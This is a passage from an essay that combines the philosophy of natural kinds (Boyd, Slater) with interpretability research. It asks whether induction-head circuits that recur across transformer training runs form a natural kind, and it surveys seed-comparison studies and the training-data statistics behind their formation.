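# Why the same circuits form in separate training runs, and whether the causes can ground a natural kind

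## Property-cluster kinds, homeostatic mechanisms and induction heads

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights, and an automatic procedure then adjusts them using examples. Two networks that start from different random values end up with different weights, but researchers often find similar circuits inside them. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-studied circuit contains the induction head, a component of language models that continues a repeated sequence the way it went before.

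Researchers commonly talk as if "induction head" named a kind of thing, as "sparrow" or "liver cell" does. They study examples in a few networks and expect the findings to hold in networks that nobody has examined. Whether that expectation is justified depends on whether induction heads form a natural kind, a grouping that supports reliable inference and explanation because it matches causal structure in the world. On one leading theory, a group of things is a natural kind when some causal process keeps its members' shared properties occurring together. For induction heads, the four obvious candidates for that process are the statistics of the training text, the training objective (the quantity that training reduces), the network's architecture (the fixed layout of its parts) and the dynamics of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

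### Boyd's account of kinds

Philosophers long thought that a natural kind was defined by an essence, a property that every member has and nothing else has. For water, the usual candidate is its molecular structure, H2O. Biological species never fitted this view well, because it is hard to find a trait that all members of a species share and no other creature has. Serpico and Guala (2025) report in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* that philosophers of science have largely abandoned essences. They describe the view that kinds are clusters of properties as the most prominent replacement, but say it still raises a number of worries.

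The modern cluster view comes from the philosopher Richard Boyd, who applied it to biology in the essay *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999). Boyd begins with a family of properties that occur together in many cases. They do so contingently, since no definition requires it. Either the presence of some of the properties makes the others more likely, or an underlying process tends to maintain them all, or both. Boyd describes this as "metaphorically (sometimes literally)" a sort of homeostasis, the physiologists' word for the way a body keeps its temperature steady. The cluster and the process together define a homeostatic property cluster (HPC) kind, and the process is the kind's homeostatic mechanism. This mechanism can be any causal process that keeps the properties together, whether inside the kind's members or in their surroundings.

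House sparrows tend to have a stout bill that cracks seeds, a chirping call, a habit of nesting in holes in buildings and, in the males, a grey crown and a black bib. These traits occur together for causal rather than logical reasons. The causes are of the sort that Boyd lists for species in general: gene exchange within the population and reproductive isolation from others, common selection pressures, limits on how a body can develop, and the organisms' own effects on their niche. As the theory predicts, the cluster is imperfect. A male without pigment has no black bib, and a laboratory sparrow may never nest in a wall, but both are still house sparrows. Boyd also allows that some of the mechanisms may be missing in a given case, and that some borderline cases will have no right answer.

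For Boyd, a theory of natural kinds explains how classification helps people frame projectible hypotheses. A category is projectible when findings about the members already observed extend reliably to the rest. A pattern alone does not justify extending findings in this way. In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2015) borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a ball on an unbiased roulette wheel lands on red a hundred times in a row. An observer who has watched the first fifty spins has no good reason to predict red on the fifty-first, because nothing connects the spins already seen with the next one. By contrast, a biologist who dissects twenty house sparrows and finds the same gut anatomy in each can expect it in the twenty-first, because common descent and common selection have shaped all of them.

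### How a language model works and learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, "interpretability" becomes two tokens, "interpret" and "ability" (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *HeadVis*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

In initial training, the model practises predicting the next token. At each position in a training text, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that actually followed and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The lower that probability, the larger the loss. Gradient descent then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction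 that lowers it. This is repeated on fresh text many thousands of times. The starting weights come from a random-number generator, and the number used to start the generator is called the seed. A training run is one training from one random starting point on given data.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. The vector begins as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer in turn reads it and adds its results to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and, in ordinary transformers, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each position separately. Only the attention heads move information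 between positions.

A head determines separately where it takes information from and what information it moves. To determine where, it computes a query vector q<sub>i</sub> at the current position i and a key vector k<sub>j</sub> at each position j up to and including i. The dot product q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> measures how well the query and key match, and a normalising function turns these scores into attention weights A<sub>ij</sub> that add up to 1. "Attending to position j" means that A<sub>ij</sub> is large. To move the information, the head computes a value vector v<sub>j</sub> at each position, forms the weighted sum Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> v<sub>j</sub>, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

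### The induction circuit on a short sequence

Suppose a model is given the four tokens "Mira Voss met Mira", and the name never appeared in its training data. In-weights learning cannot help it predict the next token, because that relies on associations stored during training. But the model can use the fact that "Voss" followed "Mira" earlier in the text. Using information in the current input this way, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

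An induction circuit uses the clue through two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the position just before it and writes information about the token there into the residual stream. The vector at "Voss" then encodes both that the token is "Voss" and that "Mira" came before it.

| Position | Token | Record that the previous-token head writes | Match with the query "Mira" from position 4 |
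|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira | none | no |
| 2 | Voss | preceded by "Mira" | yes |
| 3 | met | preceded by "Voss" | no |
| 4 | Mira | preceded by "met" | no |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 4, it forms its query from the current token, "Mira". It forms its keys from the records that the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at position 2 and the head attends to "Voss" instead of the earlier "Mira". The value side of the head then copies the identity of the attended token into the stream at position 4, which raises the probability of "Voss" as the next token.

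Elhage and colleagues identify the one-token shift in the keys as the central trick, and they use the term K-composition for the arrangement in which one head's output feeds another's keys. The induction head needs an earlier head because its attention score depends on what the stream contains at two positions, and the stream at "Voss" does not contain the identity of the preceding token until that head puts it there. For any tokens A and B, the rule takes a sequence of the form A B ... A and predicts B. To check this, Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens three times over, so that knowing which words usually follow which could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

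A second construction gives the same result. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report evidence of it in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Here the earlier head attends from the second "Mira" back to the first and fetches its position, 1. The induction head adds one and attends to position 2. An observer who saw only where the induction head attends and what it predicts could not tell the two constructions apart. *Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough of the circuit, says that the position-based version seems to form less easily, and that it cannot form in some transformers because they never place position information in the residual stream.

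### The properties in the cluster

Olsson and colleagues concede that the first description of induction heads defined them vaguely. It applied the name to heads with "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together", a phrase that closely resembles Boyd's account of natural kinds. The candidate cluster has five properties: the attention pattern, the copying effect, the two-part composition, an early and abrupt onset in training, and a contribution to in-context learning.

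Researchers measure the attention pattern with a prefix-matching score. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) give the model fifty random tokens r<sub>1</sub> ... r<sub>50</sub> and then the same fifty again, r′<sub>1</sub> ... r′<sub>50</sub>. They sum the head's attention from each repeated token r′<sub>i</sub> to r<sub>i+1</sub>, the token that followed its first occurrence. Averaging over a thousand such sequences and dividing by the head's total attention gives a score between 0 and 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best score in each of eight small open models lies between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 for a head that attends at random.

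Copying is a separate property, because a head could attend to B and do something else with it. Olsson and colleagues therefore score it separately, and the two scores can differ widely. In their 13-billion-parameter model, a head that copies text literally scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. When a text repeats the same content in English, French and German, another head attends to the word that comes next in the other language. It scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, perhaps because later layers have to process its output further. Olsson and colleagues count both heads as induction heads.

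The composition is harder to check because it requires reading the weights, which researchers can do with confidence mainly in small models without MLPs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports in a review of the field that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, even if the principle of passing context between layers and retrieving by match survives. This has led to some confusion. Alexandre Variengien, in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, notes that Anthropic's researchers defined induction heads first by mechanism, in toy models, and then by behaviour. *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI* adds that the two definitions do not cover quite the same heads, because heads that pass the behavioural test often implement other heuristics, even in very small models.

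That is a problem for a strict definition, but it is to be expected on Boyd's account, where neither the behaviour nor the mechanism is the essence of the kind. Both belong to the cluster, and how often they occur together is an empirical question. A researcher who selects heads by their prefix-matching score therefore cannot use the high scores as evidence of clustering, and has to look for that evidence in the heads' other properties.

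Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training for the large models. The training loss shows a visible bump in the same window. This onset is a fact about a head's history, but a property cluster may include relations to other things as well as intrinsic features, so it can include the onset.

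In-context learning needs the most care, because the phrase covers two different abilities. Olsson and colleagues measured how much more context improves prediction, by subtracting the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th. This gain rose from less than 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4 nats while induction heads were forming. When they removed the heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the gain disappeared. For their largest models they had only correlations, and they presented the case there as circumstantial.

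Yin and Steinhardt looked instead at few-shot accuracy, which measures how well a model handles a new case after seeing ten worked examples of a task. In 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples illustrate. Since some heads do a little of both, they kept the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads did much more. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning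 in Language Models* (2026) reports a compatible pattern over texts of 4,096 tokens, in which the damage from removing function-vector heads largely levels off while the damage from removing induction heads grows with position. The cluster should therefore include the narrower property of helping a model to predict later tokens from earlier ones, rather than few-shot learning in general.

Even the narrower contribution varies between models. *Reading Without a Reader* reports the effect of removing the best induction head from each model, with 24 random heads removed for comparison. The effect on copying was significant in one OPT model and two Pythia models, and weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Redundancy may be part of the reason. In the model that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines most closely, five heads that pass the behavioural test account for only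 60.8 per cent of in-context copying. A larger group of connected heads accounts for virtually all of it, although most of the additional heads do almost nothing when tested individually. This property may therefore often belong to a group of heads and not to each member.

Induction heads also differ in how they handle a token that has occurred several times with different successors. Saanum (2025) shows that in the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, some attend to the latest successor and others to the earliest, while some also take account of what came before the token. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues find literal copying in early layers and looser matching in middle layers. One head matches by sound. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break that followed "dream", and so promotes a line break. Although this head matches loosely, it copies what it attends to just as a literal induction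 head does.

### The thermostat argument and four questions

Boyd's theory allows exceptions so readily that, without its requirement of a mechanism, almost any loose grouping could count as a kind. Slater uses the example of a thermostat to argue that this requirement, as it stands, is too weak.

Slater's guest room has its own thermostat, a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism. It holds the temperature steady as long as it has power. When there are no guests, he switches off the heating and the temperature follows the weather. Now suppose the thermostat tends to short out but happens to keep working, and so keeps the temperature steady, throughout a guest's stay. Slater denies that the thermostat fully explains the steadiness, because we still don't know why it didn't fail. He imagines adding a robot that switches the thermostat back on whenever it stops, but then we would need to know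 what keeps the robot going. A homeostatic mechanism therefore explains stability only if we can rely on it to keep operating.

Slater concludes that an account of kinds should require stability directly and drop the mechanism, as some other accounts do. One can accept the point about the thermostat without going that far. A defender of Boyd can reply that the theory should require a mechanism that is dependable under stated conditions. Slater considers this reply and does not object to it, but remarks that the two accounts then converge. He does not present his objections to Boyd's theory as decisive.

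He also distinguishes two senses of "stable". A cluster has instance stability when a thing that has the properties tends to keep them. It has what he calls cliquish stability when anyone who finds some of the properties in a thing can expect the rest. More formally, let F be the whole cluster and F<sub>1</sub>, F<sub>2</sub> and so on parts of it. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for many of these parts, a thing that has F<sub>i</sub> probably has F, and this would remain true under the changes of circumstance that matter to the inquiry. Projection from one case to another needs cliquish stability. Suppose a head with a high prefix-matching score appears in a new training run. If the cluster is cliquishly stable, a researcher can expect that the head also copies and that it reads from a previous-token head, even if it will lose all of these properties later in the run.

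Boyd's definition and the thermostat argument together suggest four questions to ask about any candidate cause. Neither author presents them in this form, and they are not a standard list.

1. Does it bring the cluster about?
2. Does it maintain the cluster?
3. Over what range of conditions does it do so?
4. Does it explain this cluster, and not merely the fact that training reaches some solution to the task?

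On Boyd's account, the mechanisms produce the co-occurrence of the properties, so a cause of only one property is not enough. A cause that made heads attend in the right pattern, but did not determine whether they copied, would explain the pattern but not the cluster. The natural test is to vary the candidate cause while holding everything else fixed, and see whether the properties appear, vanish or shift together.

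A cause can produce a thing without maintaining it, as a mould does with a casting. In a finished model the weights no longer change, so there is nothing to maintain. But induction heads form early in training, and gradient descent goes on adjusting the weights for the rest of the run. Even if the heads survive, that would not show that something is holding them in place. Slater observes that related species can keep shared traits simply because nothing has disturbed them, and he thinks homeostasis is the wrong metaphor for such cases.

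Like a thermostat, the cause may operate only within a limited range of conditions. This need not rule out a natural kind. Slater notes that the properties typical of a certain type of cell may cluster stably in the living body but not in a Petri dish. The cells then form a kind relative to the body. By the same reasoning, a cause that operated only in transformers trained on ordinary text could still support inferences from one such transformer to another, but not to other systems.

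The remaining demand is that a cause explain this cluster in particular. It comes from a difficulty that Slater raises about inheritance. If faithful reproduction is the mechanism behind a species, it explains why the species' traits persist but not why they go together, since it would preserve whatever traits the species happened to have. Slater is not certain how much this should trouble anyone. It is more troubling for neural networks, because any successful training must produce some way of predicting text, and at least two constructions can predict a repeated sequence. How finely to divide such constructions is open to dispute, as the philosopher Carl Craver has argued of mechanisms in general. Still, a cause that favoured only good prediction of repeated text would fit the key-shifting circuit and the position-based one equally well, so it would not explain the presence of a previous-token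 head.

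## What recurs across training runs and what varies

How much the candidate causes have to explain depends on what separate training runs have in common. Two networks might both continue repeated sequences but use different circuits to do it. They might instead have the same circuit in different layers, or in the same layers but with quite different weights.

### The universality hypothesis

Researchers suspected that circuits recur before anyone had described an induction head. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made a claim about neural networks that they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They used "feature" to mean a direction in the space of a layer's outputs that corresponds to some property of the input. Their main example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at a particular orientation. They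 had found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully.

Olah and colleagues called their claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which biologists still accept and one of which was badly wrong. They also didn't specify how similar two circuits must be to count as "analogous". Later work on vision models offers some support. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) reports that a few hundred features shared by a pair of models recover 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in both. However, its method fits one set of features to the two models together, which favours what they share.

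Olsson and colleagues carried out the first broad survey of language models and found that induction heads formed in the same early window of training in models of every size with more than one layer. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. But apart from a few experiments with a different dataset, all the models were trained on the same tokens in the same order, so something in the text at that point might have caused the heads to form together. The survey also compared models of different sizes and designs, whereas the cleanest test of recurrence changes only the random seed.

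### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what would justify extending a finding about one network to another, which is a practical form of the question of projectibility. The answer depends on what "the same circuit" means, and Trott distinguishes five ways two circuits can correspond.

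| Axis | What the two circuits share | What it would mean for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Both promote the token that came next last time |
| Developmental | When they form in training | Both appear after a few billion tokens |
| Positional | Their layer, or their relative depth | Both lie a third of the way through the network |
| Relational | Their connections to other components | Both read from a previous-token head |
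| Configurational | Their region of weight space | Both have similar query and key weights |

Trott treats a match on the functional axis as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and matches on the other four as further grounds for confidence. Position means the layer, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 2 and 5 along with their weights would not change what the network computes. In the essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott says that the configurational axis is, to Trott's knowledge, the only one that nobody has investigated for induction heads.

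Trott then tested timing and position on previous-token heads, the first half of the standard induction circuit. The test used Pythia, a family of open language models that comes with snapshots from throughout training. Trott took nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same data. For each head, Trott measured the average attention from each token in an English sentence to the token before it:

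R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ<sub>i=2..n</sub> A<sub>i,i−1</sub>

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and a head that always attends to the preceding token scores 1. Trott tracked each network's highest score across 16 snapshots.

The score began to climb at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. The trajectories of two networks of the same size but with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for networks of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and reached a higher peak.

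The correlations slightly overstate the agreement, because any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, and most of the snapshots come from the first 1,000 steps. The onset is better evidence, since the fitted curve places it between steps 512 and 2,000, a narrow window in a run of 143,000 steps.

The position of previous-token heads varied more. In the smallest model, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and their position was even less consistent across model sizes. Trott concludes that the heads appear at systematic times but not in systematic places. Trott measured only attention, so the study does not establish that the heads pass on information about the preceding token, or that an induction head uses it.

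### The induction circuit in four seeds

A smaller study, *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), covers the whole circuit in four attention-only models, each with two layers and about 3 million parameters. The models had different starting weights and were trained on their text in different orders. Earlier work on the same models had identified the heads involved in induction. In the table, 1:6 means head 6 in layer 1, and layers count from 0. A current-token head attends to the token at its own position.

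| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1 and 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6 and 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0 and 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1 and 1:3 |

Every seed forms both halves of the induction circuit, but the seeds differ in which heads make it up and how many there are. The halves appear in the same layers across seeds, but this means little, since an induction head has to read from a head in an earlier layer and these models have only two layers.

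The timing is more informative. Previous-token heads begin to form in one stage of training and induction heads in the next, and the boundaries between stages differ only slightly from seed to seed. Each seed's run trains on the text in a different order, so the common timing cannot depend on every run reaching the same passage at the same point in training. This removes much of the doubt about the survey by Olsson and colleagues, at least for a very small model.

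Wang and colleagues also compared the seeds without choosing heads in advance. They estimated how the loss responds to small random changes in the weights. If the changes to a head that make the model worse overall also make it worse at predicting a particular token, the head presumably helps to predict that token. For each token in its context, they gave each of the 16 heads a number, called a susceptibility, that measures this relationship. They then used the 16 numbers to place every token on a map.

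The four maps look much alike. Word endings, numerals and tokens that complete a repeated sequence each occupy similar regions in every seed, and Wang and colleagues describe a "universal body plan". All four maps also have a protruding "spacing fin", made of space characters that follow other spaces. The fin developed differently across seeds, with a cluster of these tokens first splitting off from the rest in only two of the four.

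The overall resemblance is weaker evidence than it appears. In the seed that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, a single dimension accounts for 95 per cent of the variation and reflects only whether the heads in general favour or oppose a token. The second dimension accounts for less than 3 per cent but is more informative about induction, because it separates repeated sequences from other text. An earlier analysis of the same models treated each layer separately and found that, in all four seeds, the heads in the table contributed strongly to their layer's second dimension. The same functional division therefore reappears across seeds, although differently numbered heads are responsible for it.

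### Matching every head across retrainings

Both of these studies concern heads with a known function. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all the heads in a network, regardless of function. They trained transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with and without MLPs, and with two versions of gradient descent, running each of these 24 configurations 50 times from different seeds. They also trained two configurations with the 12-layer design of GPT-2 small, five times each.

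Their stability score measures how well a head can be matched in other runs. For each of 100 short prompts, a head h produces a grid of attention weights, with a row for every position. Bali and colleagues compare this grid with the one from a head h′ in the same layer of another run, using cosine similarity. This equals 1 if the two grids have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap at all. The average over the prompts is s(h, h′). They keep only the best match in each of the other N − 1 runs and average those:

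S(h) = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ<sub>n</sub> max<sub>h′ in run n</sub> s(h, h′)

If a head's best match scored 0.9 in one retraining and 0.5 in another, the head's stability would be 0.7, the average of the two. The numbering of the heads does not affect the score, because it uses the best match.

In the 8-layer model with MLPs and 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then recovered towards the end. Deeper models had a larger dip. Allowing matches between heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches still came from the same layer, although some in the middle of the network came from neighbouring layers. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. In later layers, removing an unstable head tended to damage predictions more than removing a stable one, though the correlations were small and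 noisy.

The first layer could score 1.0 without containing the same set of specialists every time. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle are more distinct. If all the heads in a layer have nearly the same attention pattern, each will easily match one in another run. The score of 0.70 is an average over heads with many different functions, so it may not apply to induction heads. An induction head shows its typical pattern only where a sequence repeats, and short prompts may contain few repeats.

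Heads were more stable across runs when models were trained with AdamW instead of Adam. Adam, a common version of gradient descent, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. The switch improved stability in all the attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, but helped little in shallower models with MLPs. It hardly changed prediction quality, so two training procedures can produce models that predict about equally well but differ in how closely their runs resemble one another.

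Bali and colleagues suspect that the weights grow too freely without weight decay. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable in all 18 configurations with four or more layers, though the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. This is only a correlation, but the AdamW comparison supports their explanation, because they changed only the optimiser there.

The residual stream, to which all the heads write, was more stable across seeds than the heads were. But Bali and colleagues measured the stream differently, using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether inputs that are represented similarly in one network are also represented similarly in another, regardless of the particular numbers that represent them. The scores for the stream and the heads are therefore not on a common scale, and the size of the gap between them means little.

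### Networks that differ by a rotation

Comparing the numbers directly gives a very different result. A transformer's residual stream has no natural set of axes. If an engineer rotated the whole space and adjusted every component that reads from it or writes to it to match, all the dot products would stay the same. The network's predictions would too, leaving aside some details of how it rescales the stream. Two networks could therefore do identical computations while their vectors looked unrelated.

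*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one seed, which is a small network that learns a long list of feature directions and rebuilds each residual-stream vector from a few of them. On the other seeds, the SAE's reconstructions from the third layer on were worse on average than guessing the mean vector every time. McCann then ran one batch of text through the original network and the new one, and found the single rotation that best aligned their vectors. After this correction, the same SAE accounted for 85 to 99 per cent of the variance, depending on the layer. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

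The evidence that the features are the same apart from the rotation is weaker. In McCann's parallel experiment on a tiny transformer that checks nested brackets, an SAE could reconstruct even random noise with the right mean and covariance, accounting for 94 to 98 per cent of its variance. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that the rotation aligns the general spread of the vectors. A stricter test is whether a given feature is active on the same tokens in both networks. In the Pythia seeds, the average correlation was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so the rotation recovers a good part of the match between features, but far from all of it.

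The weights matched less well. In the bracket-checking model, McCann searched for the rotation and reordering of parts that brought two seeds' weights closest together. In the worst-matching set of weights, the mean squared difference was still 0.26 to 0.30, far above the threshold of 0.001 set in advance. Yet three of the four pairs of seeds made almost identical predictions. A search like this can miss the best alignment, so a close match between the weights could still exist. But the components' roles also differed. The effects of removing components from the first seed correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects of removing their counterparts from another seed.

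Rotating the residual stream doesn't change attention weights, because they depend only on dot products, so rotation does not explain the instability that Bali and colleagues found in middle layers. Centred kernel alignment is also unaffected by rotation, which may be one reason the residual stream looked so steady in their study.

### Variation that comes from the search method

Some apparent differences between circuits come from the automatic search programs that researchers often use to find them. A program can return a different circuit each time it runs on the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect for a copying task that relies on induction.

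Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model had to predict the target. The researchers used a search method called ACDC, which starts with all the connections between a network's components, tests them one at a time and discards each one whose removal barely changes the output. The remaining connections form the circuit. The researchers applied ACDC to five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. They drew three fresh samples of words for each combination of model and word set, which produced 75 circuits.

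The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Even for circuits from the same network and word-frequency band, found using different samples of words, the overlap averaged only 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. Circuits for different frequency bands overlapped slightly less, by 0.01 to 0.03. Each network therefore appears to have somewhat different circuits for rare and common words.

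Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable sign that these circuits compute anything different. Connections found in only one band's circuit improved performance on the other bands almost as much as on that band. Only 1 to 2 per cent of these connections appeared in all three samples, and by themselves they could not do the task at all. The connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuit's performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Between 85 and 100 per cent of the standard induction circuit lay among the connections common to all bands.

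To check whether their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different parts of the network, and the original tests detected this difference. The tests could still miss specialisation at a finer scale, such as in individual features.

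Low overlap between the circuits of two seeds is therefore not enough to show that their mechanisms differ. The heads must first be matched across the two networks, and the overlap must be clearly lower than the overlap between repeated searches of one network. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections found in most of the searches. The attention scores used by Trott and by Bali and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't involve searching for a subset of connections, so the variation in those studies comes from the networks themselves.

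Some more distantly related models do differ in mechanism. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) compares how models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters determine which of two numbers is larger. Models in the Qwen family rely on a few localised attention heads that write the relevant signal. In other families, the information appears much earlier and is spread over many components. The families therefore differ in where and how the computation happens, not just in which connections they use. But they also differ in data, architecture and training procedure, so the comparison cannot show which of these is responsible.

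### The levels at which circuits recur

Across training runs, circuits are most alike in function. Olsson and colleagues found attention heads that continue repeated sequences in every model they surveyed with more than one layer, and Wang and colleagues found them in all four seeds they examined. Circuits also form at closely matching times across seeds of one design, and at fairly similar times across model sizes within a family.

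Composition also seems to recur strongly, but the evidence comes from only four seeds of a two-layer model and five Pythia models, with one network of each size. It would take a similar study of many seeds of a larger model to show how often the position-based construction appears instead of the key-shifting one.

Across training runs, heads of a given type tend to form at a similar depth, but their layer can shift by one or more, and the number of heads that share a function also varies. The weights are the least consistent and do not match even after researchers allow for rotation and reordering.

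The four candidate causes therefore need to explain why training produces an induction head that reads from a previous-token head, and why this happens early. They do not have to explain why the induction head is head 6 rather than head 1, or why its weights have particular values. Comparing seeds of one model cannot show which cause is responsible, because the runs share their data, objective, architecture and optimiser. To find out, researchers have to change one of these at a time.

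## Statistics of the training data

The training text is an obvious suspect. If repetition in that text produces induction heads, changing the repetition alone should change whether they form.

### Why repetition favours copying

Suppose the name "Mira Voss" is absent from a model's training data, and the model gives "Voss" a probability of 1 in 10,000 after "Mira". Its loss on that token is about 9.2 nats. If an induction head raises the probability to one half at the second mention, the loss falls to about 0.7 nats. The reduction is much smaller for a familiar pair such as "New York", because the model can store the pair in its weights and predict "York" without using an earlier mention.

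The largest savings therefore come from items that are rare overall but recur within a document, such as surnames, technical terms and variable names in code. Linguists use the term "burstiness" for this tendency to occur several times in one document and not at all in most others.

For an induction head to form, a word has to recur in the training text with the same successor. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives the example of "Avada", which "Kedavra" often follows in texts about Harry Potter. Text generated by choosing each token at random given only the one before it often lacks such repeats, because a word can have a different successor each time. The paper argues that this prevents an induction head from emerging. A two-layer transformer can learn the circuit when certain pairs always stay together within a sequence.

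### Burstiness, rare classes and skewed frequencies

The idea that such statistics matter goes back to an experiment with images. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, with a ninth character for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or look for the answer earlier in the sequence. In bursty sequences, three of the first eight characters belonged to the same class as the ninth.

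The test for in-context learning used characters that the network had never seen, with arbitrary labels. Performance improved as the proportion of bursty sequences increased, and as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer. Both changes reduced memorisation. In-context learning and memorisation coexisted best when class frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, in which an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this distribution.

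These tests measured what the networks could do but did not look for a circuit. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the main effects in a much smaller network, with two single-head attention layers and a classifier, and traced them to an induction head. Before in-context learning appeared, the heads had no clear attention pattern. Then, in all six seeds, two patterns emerged abruptly and together. In the first layer, tokens began to attend to the token just before them, and in the second layer, the item to be labelled began to attend to the correct label.

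Reddy suggests that memorising and copying develop independently, at rates that depend on the data, until the loss is close to zero. More classes slow memorising, while more examples in the sequence speed up copying. If the classes follow a Zipfian distribution, the network can memorise the common ones and still benefit from copying on the many rare ones.

One of Reddy's results does not extend easily to language. When some training sequences were not guaranteed to contain an example of the right class, the network always ended up memorising. In ordinary text, the next word often has not appeared earlier, yet language models trained on such text do form induction heads. Memorising can bring the loss to zero in a task with fixed labels, but not on text full of unfamiliar names.

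### How much repetition is enough

In *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) took up the same question for next-token prediction. They cut natural English text from CC-100, a corpus of web pages, into pieces of 64 tokens. They then chose which pieces to include so as to vary the proportion with at least one repeated pair of tokens, and kept the rest of the training the same. Models trained on a higher proportion of pieces with repeats finished training with higher prefix-matching scores.

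This test does not distinguish a piece with one repeat from a piece with ten. For finer control, Aoyama and colleagues separated two quantities that burstiness combines. Frequency, written P(A,B,...,A), is the proportion of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability, written P(B | A,B,...,A), is the proportion of those recurring tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

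In the ten-token sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens have all occurred before, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. The second A is followed by B again, and the second E is followed by F again. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F. Two of the four recurrences repeat an earlier pair, so the reliability is 0.5.

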